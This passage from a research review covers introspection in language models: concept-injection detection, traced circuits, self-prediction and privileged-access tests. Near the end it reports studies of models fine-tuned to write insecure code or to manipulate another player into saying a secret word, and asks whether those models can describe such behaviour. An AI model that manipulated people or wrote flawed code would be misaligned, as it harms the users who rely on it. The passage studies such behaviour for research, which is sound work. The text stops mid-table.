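The bias is weaker in larger models, but factual questions may be too easy a test for it, since a small disturbance is unlikely to make a model unsure whether humans can breathe underwater. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on control questions of varying difficulty. Injections moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers and by up to 8 points on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, they moved it by up to 25.8 points. The largest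 shift on the question about injections was 39.1 points, but under several prompts the shift was larger on the questions the model often gets wrong. A model also has little basis for answering a question about its own activations, so part of what looks like detection may be injections shifting any weakly held "no" toward "yes".

Lederman and Mahowald found something similar when they kept the experiment's wording but changed what it asked about. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. They regard its answers at those layers as a bias specific to the prompt. At layer 30 with the highest strength, where its claims about itself were more frequent, Qwen also said that it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of cases, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 per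 cent. It claimed to have received an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so a real effect remains at these layers, but it is smaller than the raw detection rate.

Comparisons with random vectors also have a weakness. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced the concept vector with random noise of the same length and saw almost no shift toward "yes". Ferrara objects in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that a random vector may hardly affect a model's computation while a concept vector of the same length disrupts it badly. A fairer control would be a random disturbance strong enough to disrupt the computation equally.

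Hahami and colleagues instead asked questions that a push toward "yes" cannot help with. They listed ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked Llama for that sentence's number. The model was right up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. In a second task they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for a position. The model was right in up to 83 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent for guessing, and did better when the strengths were further apart.

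So even an 8-billion-weight model can use information about where its activations have changed. It could do this only for injections in the first few layers, and the ability disappeared by about layer 10, whereas Lindsey's best results came from injections two thirds of the way through the model. Early layers mostly represent the words themselves, so a disturbance there may make a sentence read like strange text. The model could then find the right sentence by picking the odd one, without representing anything about its own processing. Ferrara cites evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish changes made to their internal states from changes made to their input.

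*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests for this confusion in six models that read images as well as text. Each model sees a picture and must name the main object in it, say whether there is an injected thought, and name the injected concept. Given a picture of a laptop and an injection of "airplane", it should answer "laptop", "yes" and "airplane". The answer fails if the model claims to see an airplane, because it has then mistaken the injected concept for part of the picture.

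### A detector shaped by post-training

The most detailed account of a mechanism comes from Macar and colleagues, who worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer open model from Google. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37. At a strength of 4, the model reported an injected thought in about 39 per cent of trials and gave no false alarms. Detection rates ranged from 97 per cent for "trees" to zero for "monuments".

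The pattern held when the prompt said that injections were rare, invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, or penalised it for mentioning a concept at all. It became unreliable when the prompt did not mention injections or only hinted at them, and when the researchers recast the exchange as a story or a dialogue between two named characters.

Their case against a simple bias rests partly on geometry. Suppose a model said "yes" whenever the injected vector pointed along some fixed direction *d*. For two concepts A and B, the signal from injecting their difference would be

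$$d^{\top}(v_A - v_B) = -\,d^{\top}(v_B - v_A)$$

so if A minus B triggered a "yes", B minus A could not. Among 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both orders triggered detection in 23.3 per cent. The same was true of only 3.2 per cent of pairs that it usually missed. A single "yes" direction can't produce this result, although Macar and colleagues found that one direction does account for a good part of the differences between concepts.

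The researchers traced the circuit with transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder imitates one MLP and represents what the MLP adds to the residual stream as a sum of a few features from a long list. The researchers found two groups of features that matter in the circuit.

*Gate* features, mostly from layer 45 upwards, push the model toward answering "no". They are most active when nothing has been injected, and injecting a vector or its negative makes them less active. *Evidence carriers* sit in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection grows stronger in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. Some respond to the content of the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and abrupt changes of subject in ordinary text.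 There are hundreds of thousands of them, and no small group is essential.

An injection of "bread" would thus activate many carriers, which turn down the gates that support the default "no". Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the strongest gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model falsely claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Resetting the features that most strongly promote "yes" made no difference.

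Resetting the gates affected naming much less than detection. When the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves and let the model complete it, resetting the gates lowered the rate of correct names only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Gemma therefore appears to detect and name injections by largely separate routes, as Lederman and Mahowald inferred for Qwen from its behaviour.

These results leave some room for the bias explanation. Many gate features respond to text just before or inside negative answers of all kinds, so suppressing them might weaken other doubtful "no" answers. That would fit the results on the control questions about snakes' eyelids and feeling hands, though nobody has shown that the same features are responsible. The detector and the bias could be one circuit that turns off a default denial when it detects a disturbance.

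Macar and colleagues found that the ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one arises in post-training. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection and in about the same share of trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published checkpoints from each stage of training, the ability emerged with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, did not produce the ability.

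They confirmed this with their own short training runs. The table shows detections minus false alarms, and how often the model both reported a thought and named it correctly.

| Training of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detections minus false alarms (points) | Detected and named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning | +14.4 | 7.0 |
| DPO directly on the base model | +8.4 | 2.4 |
| Imitating the preferred answers only | −13.5 | 4.6 |
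| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0 |

A negative score means that the model reported a planted thought more often when there was none than when there was one. Preference data from any one subject area was enough to produce the ability, and no particular area was necessary, so the ability doesn't come from examples about introspection. How a contrast between better and worse answers produces it is still unexplained.

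Post-training also seems to suppress this ability. Earlier work had shown that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Macar and colleagues suspected that the training that teaches models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the refusal direction from Gemma, detection at a strength of 2 rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The model both noticed and named the concept in 24.1 per cent of trials, up from 4.6. The extra false alarms are too few to explain the gain, but a monitor that gave a false alarm in one of every fourteen normal cases would be a nuisance.

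Macar and colleagues obtained a larger gain by training a single vector and adding it to the output of one MLP in every forward pass. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 points and correct naming by 54.7, still without false alarms. Because the vector is the same in every trial, it contains no information about whether the researchers injected a concept or which one they injected, so that information must already have been in the activations. They think the vector mainly makes the model more likely to report what it detects.

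### A signal that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for detection inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as well as in its answers. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the prewritten first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about it. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through attention to information stored from earlier tokens. This is a stricter test than Lindsey's main one, in which the injection continues throughout the answer.

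The model almost never reported an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. But the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's vector into word probabilities, showed a difference between the two cases that emerged around layer 48 and peaked between layers 58 and 62. In those layers, the probability of "yes" with an injection approached 100 per cent under some prompts. The last two or three layers then reduced it sharply. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in their larger models. When these models denied detecting anything, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

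A more informative prompt made the model's reports of injections more accurate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document that explained how a model can access its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" then rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent with an injection, but only from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent without one. Adding a cheerful text about gardening or a history of introspection in psychology had much less effect.

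They also tested whether the middle layers contained the identity of the concept, by having the model choose from a numbered list of nine. They measured the result with mutual information, which expresses how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

*X* is the injected concept and *Y* is the chosen one. *I* ranges from 0 bits, if the choices are unrelated to the injections, to log₂ 9 (about 3.17) bits, if they are always right. It reached 1.66 bits with the best of 24 prompts. The readings were correct 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming" and 89 per cent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

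This result bears on whether detection ignores content. Some of the content clearly survives in the stored activations, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that this does not show that the model's detection mechanism has access to it. Leftover steering that makes one option more likely could explain the result from the list, and the two studies do not settle the question.

Prompts had large and erratic effects. In Qwen 32B, balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates with and without an injection, ranged from 50.1 to 84 per cent. The best result came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, preceded by meaningless filler text. A prompt that falsely said the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights worked about as well as one that correctly described a change to its activations, so the model evidently could not tell which kind of change it had undergone. The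 document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B, but with the same document Qwen 72B reached 88.6 per cent, the highest of the three models.

### Training models to notice

If the signal is present but does not reach the answer, training should be able to connect the two. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models with LoRA adapters to report injections and name the injected concept. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. No model gave a false alarm after training. The table shows five of the seven models.

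| Model | Detection before (%) | Detection after (%) | Concept named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |

The skill extended to new concepts, but only when their vectors pointed in directions similar to those the training method produced. That method took a simple difference of averages, like Lindsey's. Rivera and Africa then computed concept vectors in other ways and gave them all the same length. The trained Gemma detected at least 64 per cent of the vectors from each method whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original kind, and almost none from the other methods.

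The training set partly explains this. One example in eight contained a random vector, and the model learned to treat these as noise. In the test it rejected 94 per cent of random vectors, which the study scored as correct. But a random vector also changes the model's activations, so a model that reported any interference would have answered yes.

Training lowered Gemma's score on a set of school maths problems from 82.8 to 13 per cent. Qwen models' scores fell less, and slightly weakening Gemma's adapter restored part of its score without reducing detection. Noticing an injection didn't help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa injected vectors meant to elicit a particular wrong answer, all five trained models gave that answer more often than their untrained versions. In Gemma the rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent. Strong injections often made untrained models produce gibberish,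 whereas the trained ones stayed fluent but gave wrong answers. The internal change that produces the report evidently does nothing to correct the rest of the computation, which matters for any plan to have models use reports about themselves to control their own behaviour.

The researchers found no separate detection module in the fine-tuned Gemma. Different injected vectors gradually rotated toward one shared direction between layers 28 and 41. Gemma transformed the vectors in a similar way without fine-tuning, but the resulting direction did not trigger a report. Fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing process to a new output, which fits Macar and colleagues' view that the ability exists before anyone elicits it.

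Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained smaller models to find the disturbed sentence among ten, a task that avoids the bias toward "yes". They averaged accuracy over many layers and strengths instead of reporting only the best setting. Accuracy rose from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent for the 1-billion-weight Llama, from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent for the 3-billion-weight model, and from 16.8 to 28.3 per cent for the 8-billion-weight model. Guessing would give 10 per cent. The training had little effect on general ability.

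The evidence for transfer is weaker than the study's summary suggests. The researchers tested the trained models on a task the models had not practised, judging which of two injections was stronger. The smallest Llama's average accuracy rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, where random guessing gives 50, although at its best layer and strength it rose from 49.9 to 100. The larger two models improved by at most 4 points and stayed below 50 per cent on average. Training can teach a model to report one kind of planted change, but neither study shows that it gives the model a general ability to observe its own states.

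### How the answer depends on the size of the model

In models with up to about 8 billion weights, the push toward "yes" best explains the answers to "Do you detect an injected thought?" It accounted for the whole effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the only model of this size in which anyone has compared the two shifts in detail. These models can often locate a disturbance in an early layer, but this looks more like finding strange input than noticing a thought.

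Gemma 3 27B offers the best evidence for a genuine detector. It gives no false alarms, its circuit can be traced, and it responds to opposite directions in a way that a simple bias cannot produce. Qwen 32B seems to have a similar signal that the last layers suppress. But most of the evidence for models of this size comes from these two, and Ferrara found no detection above chance in the answers of eight open models. The two largest open models also detect injections, but their guesses show that they mostly do so without reading the content and that their answers depend heavily on the prompt. The Claude models have no published circuit analysis, and Lindsey's controls rule out only the crudest form of the bias.

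Size alone is a poor predictor of how a model reports planted states. After the same training, Qwen 2.5 7B detected twice as many injections as Llama 3 8B, and Llama 70B and Qwen 72B responded in opposite ways to the same document. Post-training matters at least as much, but a model may learn to use information about an injection well before it learns when to say "no". Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo 3 32B could already say which sentence they had disturbed by the end of pretraining, whereas a closely related model in Macar and colleagues' study could not reliably answer a yes-or-no question about injections until DPO.

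### Which states can become words

All these experiments plant states that researchers chose because they correspond to words. A model's activations contain much else, and a study of Claude models from July 2026 suggests that most of it is not available for verbal report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of an activation that dispose a model to say particular words, now or later in the text. They named their instrument the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. For layer ℓ they computed

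$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average covers a thousand prompts, tokens *t*, and every token *t′* from *t* onward. If *J* left vectors unchanged, this method would be the logit lens. Averaging isolates a general readiness to say a word by removing effects specific to one context.

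The lens gives one direction in activation space for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as everything that can be written as a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of the model's activations never accounted for more than 10 per cent of their variation.

They then took concept vectors computed in Lindsey's way and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. In one test they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped the representation of its choice with that of another item. With all changes scaled to equal size, swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. In a version of the injected-thought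 test, injecting the J-space part also led the model to report the concept far more often than injecting the remainder did, even when the remainder was several times stronger.

Some of this was to be expected, since the lens selects directions that make words more likely, and such directions should influence what the model says. More surprisingly, the model also reasons with them. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represented "spider" without writing it, and replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

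Other processing bypassed the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there as the model read a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. So a model can respond to an anomaly using information that its verbal account contradicts. This may be related to how Gemma and Qwen detect injections they can't name, although here the anomaly was in the text.

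A question can make a state reportable. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at the right width without any number for the line's length appearing in the lens. When asked how long the line was, it brought the number into the J-space and reported it. A low share of variance at one moment therefore doesn't mean that the model could never describe the rest. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and variance is a poor measure of information.

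Still, much of what a model computes is probably hard for it to put into words, even when it does not refuse to answer. Its reports would then mainly cover the small set of concepts it tends to mention, while a tool that receives the whole activation could also use the rest.

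## Does a model know its own states better than an outside reader?

A person can tell that they are hungry without looking for signs of it, while others have to go by a rumbling stomach or a missed lunch. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access in its original sense, from the philosophy of mind. Researchers test whether a language model has anything comparable by comparing its account of itself with the account another model gives from the same information. If the other model does just as well, the first model's account may still be accurate, but the first model has no advantage in describing itself.

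*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the results as mixed on whether a model knows its own states better than an outside model does. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how similar the two models are and in whether the outside model receives only examples of the first model's behaviour or also its activations.

### Predicting one's own answers

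*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced what has become the standard test. The researchers asked a model about answers it had not given. For example, if it were asked to continue the list "France, Japan, Portugal", what would the second character of its answer be? They found the correct answer by giving the model the list in a separate conversation. They fine-tuned this model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. They then asked both models to predict the first model's behaviour on types of prompt that had not appeared in training.

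| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions (%) | Accuracy of the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other model predicted them, so GPT-4o's greater general ability cannot explain the result. More data did not close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples.

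The predictions also followed changes in behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical answers in the data. On prompts where this changed GPT-4o's answer, it predicted the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a related effect in models that learn to explain their own behaviour. The training changes their behaviour, and their explanations follow the change even though the example explanations stay fixed.

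Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it may work out "Fuji" in its middle layers and then extract the "u". An outside model that would have continued with a different mountain cannot do this. Self-simulation would also explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer on questions about a whole film review or story, which is too long to work out in one forward pass.

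The advantage was small or absent in other cases too. GPT-3.5 predicted its own behavior only 0.8 points better than another model did. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time about whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time.

Self-simulation gives a model information that the outside model lacks, but Singh and colleagues point out that it does not require the model to represent anything about its own processing. It also has little practical value here because, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who wants to know how a model would answer can run the model.

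### Reporting what drives a decision

Running a model once shows what it chooses but not why. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore tested whether models can report how much each factor counts in their decisions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on the choices of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random importance between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character chose the option with the higher total

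$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

where *o* is the option's value on an attribute and ω is that attribute's importance. The study calls these numbers attribute weights, but they are not the weights of the network.

The models saw 50 choices per character but never saw the numbers. The researchers then used new choices to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute, and asked the model in a fresh conversation to state the importance of each one. The table shows the correlation between the estimated weights and the stated ones.

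| Training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| On the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| On the choices and on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in what drove the choices, and 0.75 means about 56 per cent. Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model.

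The numbers were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and each conversation was new, so they could not have inferred them by rereading their choices. But the study does not test for privileged access, because no outside model received the same choices. An outsider might do very well, since Plunkett and colleagues recovered the importance of each attribute with a simple regression on the model's choices. They add that they did not test whether the models introspect, because the fine-tuning that taught the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them.

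### Explaining one's own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran the comparison on a model's internal workings. They used existing interpretability tools to produce correct answers and trained models on three tasks:

- Feature description: the explainer receives the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature and says what kind of text activates it.
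- Activation patching: given "Paris is the capital of", with some activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of", the explainer predicts whether the next word changes, and to what.
- Input ablation: given a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", it predicts whether the hint makes a difference to the model's answer, and what the answer becomes.

On the last two tasks, the table shows how often the explainer's prediction about Qwen3-8B was entirely correct.

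| Explainer | Activation patching (%) | Input ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The untrained model scored poorly, so the skill comes from training. The gap between the trained models supports the claim that a model explains itself best, but the only outside model tested came from another family, so the gap could also reflect a general difference between families.

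For feature descriptions, the researchers compared more explainers, all trained to describe Llama 3.1 8B. The next table gives two scores out of 100. The first is a judge model's rating of how closely each description matched the existing label. The second is for whole activations, which the explainers were not trained on, and measures how well a description predicts which tokens the vector responds to.

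| Explainer | Match with feature labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with pre-trained conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without it | 63.9 | 12.6 |

Llama 3 8B and the Instruct version are closely related to Llama 3.1 8B and describe its features as well as it does, so the explainer does not have to be the model it explains. Llama 3.1 70B is far more capable, but its activations are longer vectors, so it needs a matrix to convert the smaller model's activations. The large model did worst of all when this matrix started from random values, but it made up much of the difference when the researchers first trained the matrix to make the converted activations resemble the large model's own. Li and colleagues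 conclude that similarity between the two models' activations predicts success, but they still describe the result as privileged access.

A model also needs fewer examples to learn to explain itself. After training on 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 per cent of its final score for matching the labels. Qwen3-8B reached 35 per cent of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

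Similar activations cannot directly explain the 25-point gap on the task with hints, because the explainer receives only text. Self-simulation could explain it, since a copy of the model probably has the same knowledge and uncertainty about each question. But the gap is not a reliable finding. Binder and colleagues found no advantage on their questions about hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, nearly the same two models that Li and colleagues used, on judging claims about how a model would respond if its prompt were different. Even so, each model did as well after training on the other's behaviour as after training on its own.

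*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests the explanations that models give without special training. A model's explanation of its answer helped to predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model of another family that gave the same answer. This was true in every family, even when the other model was stronger. It was also true of Gemma 3, which, unlike the others, does not write out its reasoning before answering, so the advantage does not come only from having that reasoning to draw on. But the comparison left out models from the same family, so it cannot show whether the advantage comes from self-knowledge or from similarities within a family.

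### Comparing models that are nearly identical

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to make that separation. They used 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random weights they started from before training. One test used pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's preference shows in the probabilities it gives them:

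$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was acceptable and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model can introspect, its verbal judgements should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model.

The models' judgements did not show that they had special knowledge of their own probabilities. A model's judgements agreed more closely with the probabilities of similar models than with those of dissimilar ones, but no more closely with its own than with those of a model trained from a different random start. When the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected, if anything. A second test, on choosing the next word in ordinary and nonsensical texts, gave the same result.

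They suspect that the advantage in *Looking Inward* reflects such differences between models, because Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity. However, the 21 models had not been trained to predict themselves, which Binder and colleagues had found necessary. The correlation between verbal judgements and probabilities in the grammar test also never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, so an advantage would have been hard to detect. The null result is therefore strong evidence against spontaneous introspection about grammar but weaker evidence about what training could produce.

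*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lightweight definition of introspection that does not require privileged access. By that definition, a model may count as introspecting if it writes a passage and correctly estimates its own temperature, the setting that controls how readily the sampling program picks unlikely tokens. But in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues found that another model given the same prompt and passage estimates the temperature equally well from the style. This is unsurprising, because the program applies the temperature after the model has scored the possible next tokens, so the setting can affect the model only through the tokens already chosen.

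One proposed definition counts a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, an outsider with unlimited computing power could always do as well, for example by analysing a copy of the model. Lindsey finds this definition more compelling than the lightweight definition because it rules out a model that merely rereads what it wrote.

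### Information that the text already contains

It is also unclear whether tools that describe activations reveal more than the text does. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested Patchscopes and a trained reader on facts about the subject of a text, such as a country's currency, and neither beat a baseline that saw only the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained reader and a copy without that training, given only the text, both averaged 64 per cent correct. With Ministral, a model of similar size, the trained reader scored 61 per cent and the text-only copy 68.

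The activations may have helped the reader mainly by letting it recover the text. To test this, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and had Llama answer from the imperfect reconstruction. On most of the tasks, Llama was about as accurate as the trained reader.

They also used invented people, as Karvonen and colleagues later did, to test whether a reader can report information that only the target model has. The reader got the country of origin right 72 per cent of the time when a person's attributes fitted what the name suggested, but only 3 per cent of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes. When both names and attributes were fantasy, the reader scored zero on every attribute.

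In the more worrying reverse experiment, the reader had been trained on the fantasy biographies and the target model had not, so the activations could not contain the answers. The reader still gave the biographies' answer to 12 to 45 per cent of questions, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for some of this, but some must come from the reader's own knowledge. A reader can therefore present its own knowledge as the target model's. Activation Oracles later did somewhat better on invented people, so activations give readers some information that the text does not contain, but these tests recovered little of it.

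Singh and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* (May 2026), found a similar problem in experiments where models classify their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues split sentences into two groups by where the model's activations fell along some direction. After seeing labelled examples, the model sorted new sentences correctly far more often than chance, which seemed to show that it could access its hidden states. But when Singh and colleagues computed the direction from randomly relabelled sentences, so that it no longer matched any meaning in the text, accuracy fell to about the level of always guessing the more common group. For another set of labels, a simple classifier that saw only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model.

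The same happened with a test of whether models know if they are relying on their own knowledge or on a false claim in the prompt. A classifier that received only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50 per cent for Llama 3 70B and 57 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The models themselves scored 46 and 48 per cent.

Concept injection avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged. Singh and colleagues asked whether models that notice an injection can tell that it is an injection. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. In these trials, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

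The models' reports could thus reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues do not claim this shows that the models lack self-monitoring, and it does not, because a system could represent the content of its state correctly without knowing where the state came from.

### A reader that already fits the activations

Li and colleagues present their results as evidence of privileged access, while Singh and colleagues argue that such an advantage follows from the architecture. A model's layers already work with its own activations, so a copy of the model is better at reading them.

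Suppose that model A represents "animal" in the first entry of its vectors and "colour" in the second, and that model B does the reverse. If A's activation is (5, 1), B will read it as mostly colour. A matrix that swaps the two entries corrects this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 5\end{pmatrix}$$

A copy of A needs no such correction because it shares A's format. This gives it an advantage, but a system that never represents its own states would have it too.

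Shared format explains the feature-description results well, since close relatives of the target model matched it and a trained conversion recovered much of what the larger model had lost. But it doesn't directly account for the results in *Looking Inward*, where the models received only text. An advantage that comes from how a system is built is also still an advantage, just as human access to hunger depends on how the body is wired. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that behavioural accuracy is often not enough to settle such questions, and that researchers also need evidence that the report and the behaviour share a causal process inside the model.

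Someone who only wants a good description of an activation hardly needs to care whether the model reading it is introspecting. Barez and colleagues accordingly define the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a model can access internal information that behavioural analysis alone doesn't reliably recover. By this standard, a sibling model or a tuned copy would serve as well as the original.

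The architectural explanation is useful in practice. It may be why a reader tuned from the original model could find secret words in the altered versions, whose activations have nearly the same format. Researchers can also try converting activations into a format that a stronger model can read. In either case, they need a baseline that sees only the text, to catch answers that come from the reader's own knowledge.

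### An advantage that would help a model change itself

To modify itself deliberately, a model needs some account of what causes a behaviour, and predicting its next answer does not give it one. Of these tests, activation patching comes closest to testing for such an account, because the explainer has to predict the effect of an intervention. Qwen3-8B led Llama 3.1 8B by about 10 points on that test. But the researchers tested no close relative of Qwen, the sentences were simple statements of fact, and each replacement lasted only one forward pass.

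For self-modification, the comparison should include the strongest available outsiders, such as a sibling model, a copy saved before the change and a more capable model with the same tools. If one of them predicts the effects of changes equally well, the model can still help modify itself, but there is no reason to prefer it as the editor. The condition on computation in Song and colleagues' definition also matters, because any outsider can search by trial and error on a copy. The model's own account would have to save much of that work.

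The advantage would also have to persist after the model is changed, since an edit can make its earlier knowledge of itself out of date. The GPT-4o experiment is encouraging because the model's predictions changed with its behaviour, even though it had not been trained on questions about the new behaviour. But the predictions were right only about a third of the time and concerned details such as the second character of an answer. None of these experiments tested whether a model could identify which of its weights had changed or what the change had done.

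## Can a model say what training changed in its weights?

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a small set of new examples, which changes its weights. The model cannot read its new weights, but they change its activations and behaviour, so it might still be able to describe what the training did. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* that models sometimes can.

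Researchers fine-tuned models on choices between a risky option and a safe one. The training always favoured the risky option, but nothing in the examples labelled it as risky. In an example that Lindsey quotes, a model was asked to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recounts that a model fine-tuned to write code with security flaws could say "The code I write is insecure". The training data did not describe these behaviours, and the model was not shown any of its earlier answers when it was questioned. In a third task, models learned to manipulate another player into saying a secret word.

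In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three tasks on open models. They asked the models, among other things, whether they preferred risk or safety and which of ten words they wanted the user to say. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the trained behaviour after three kinds of training.

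| Learned behaviour | Adapter on all layers | Minimal adapter on one layer | One added vector |
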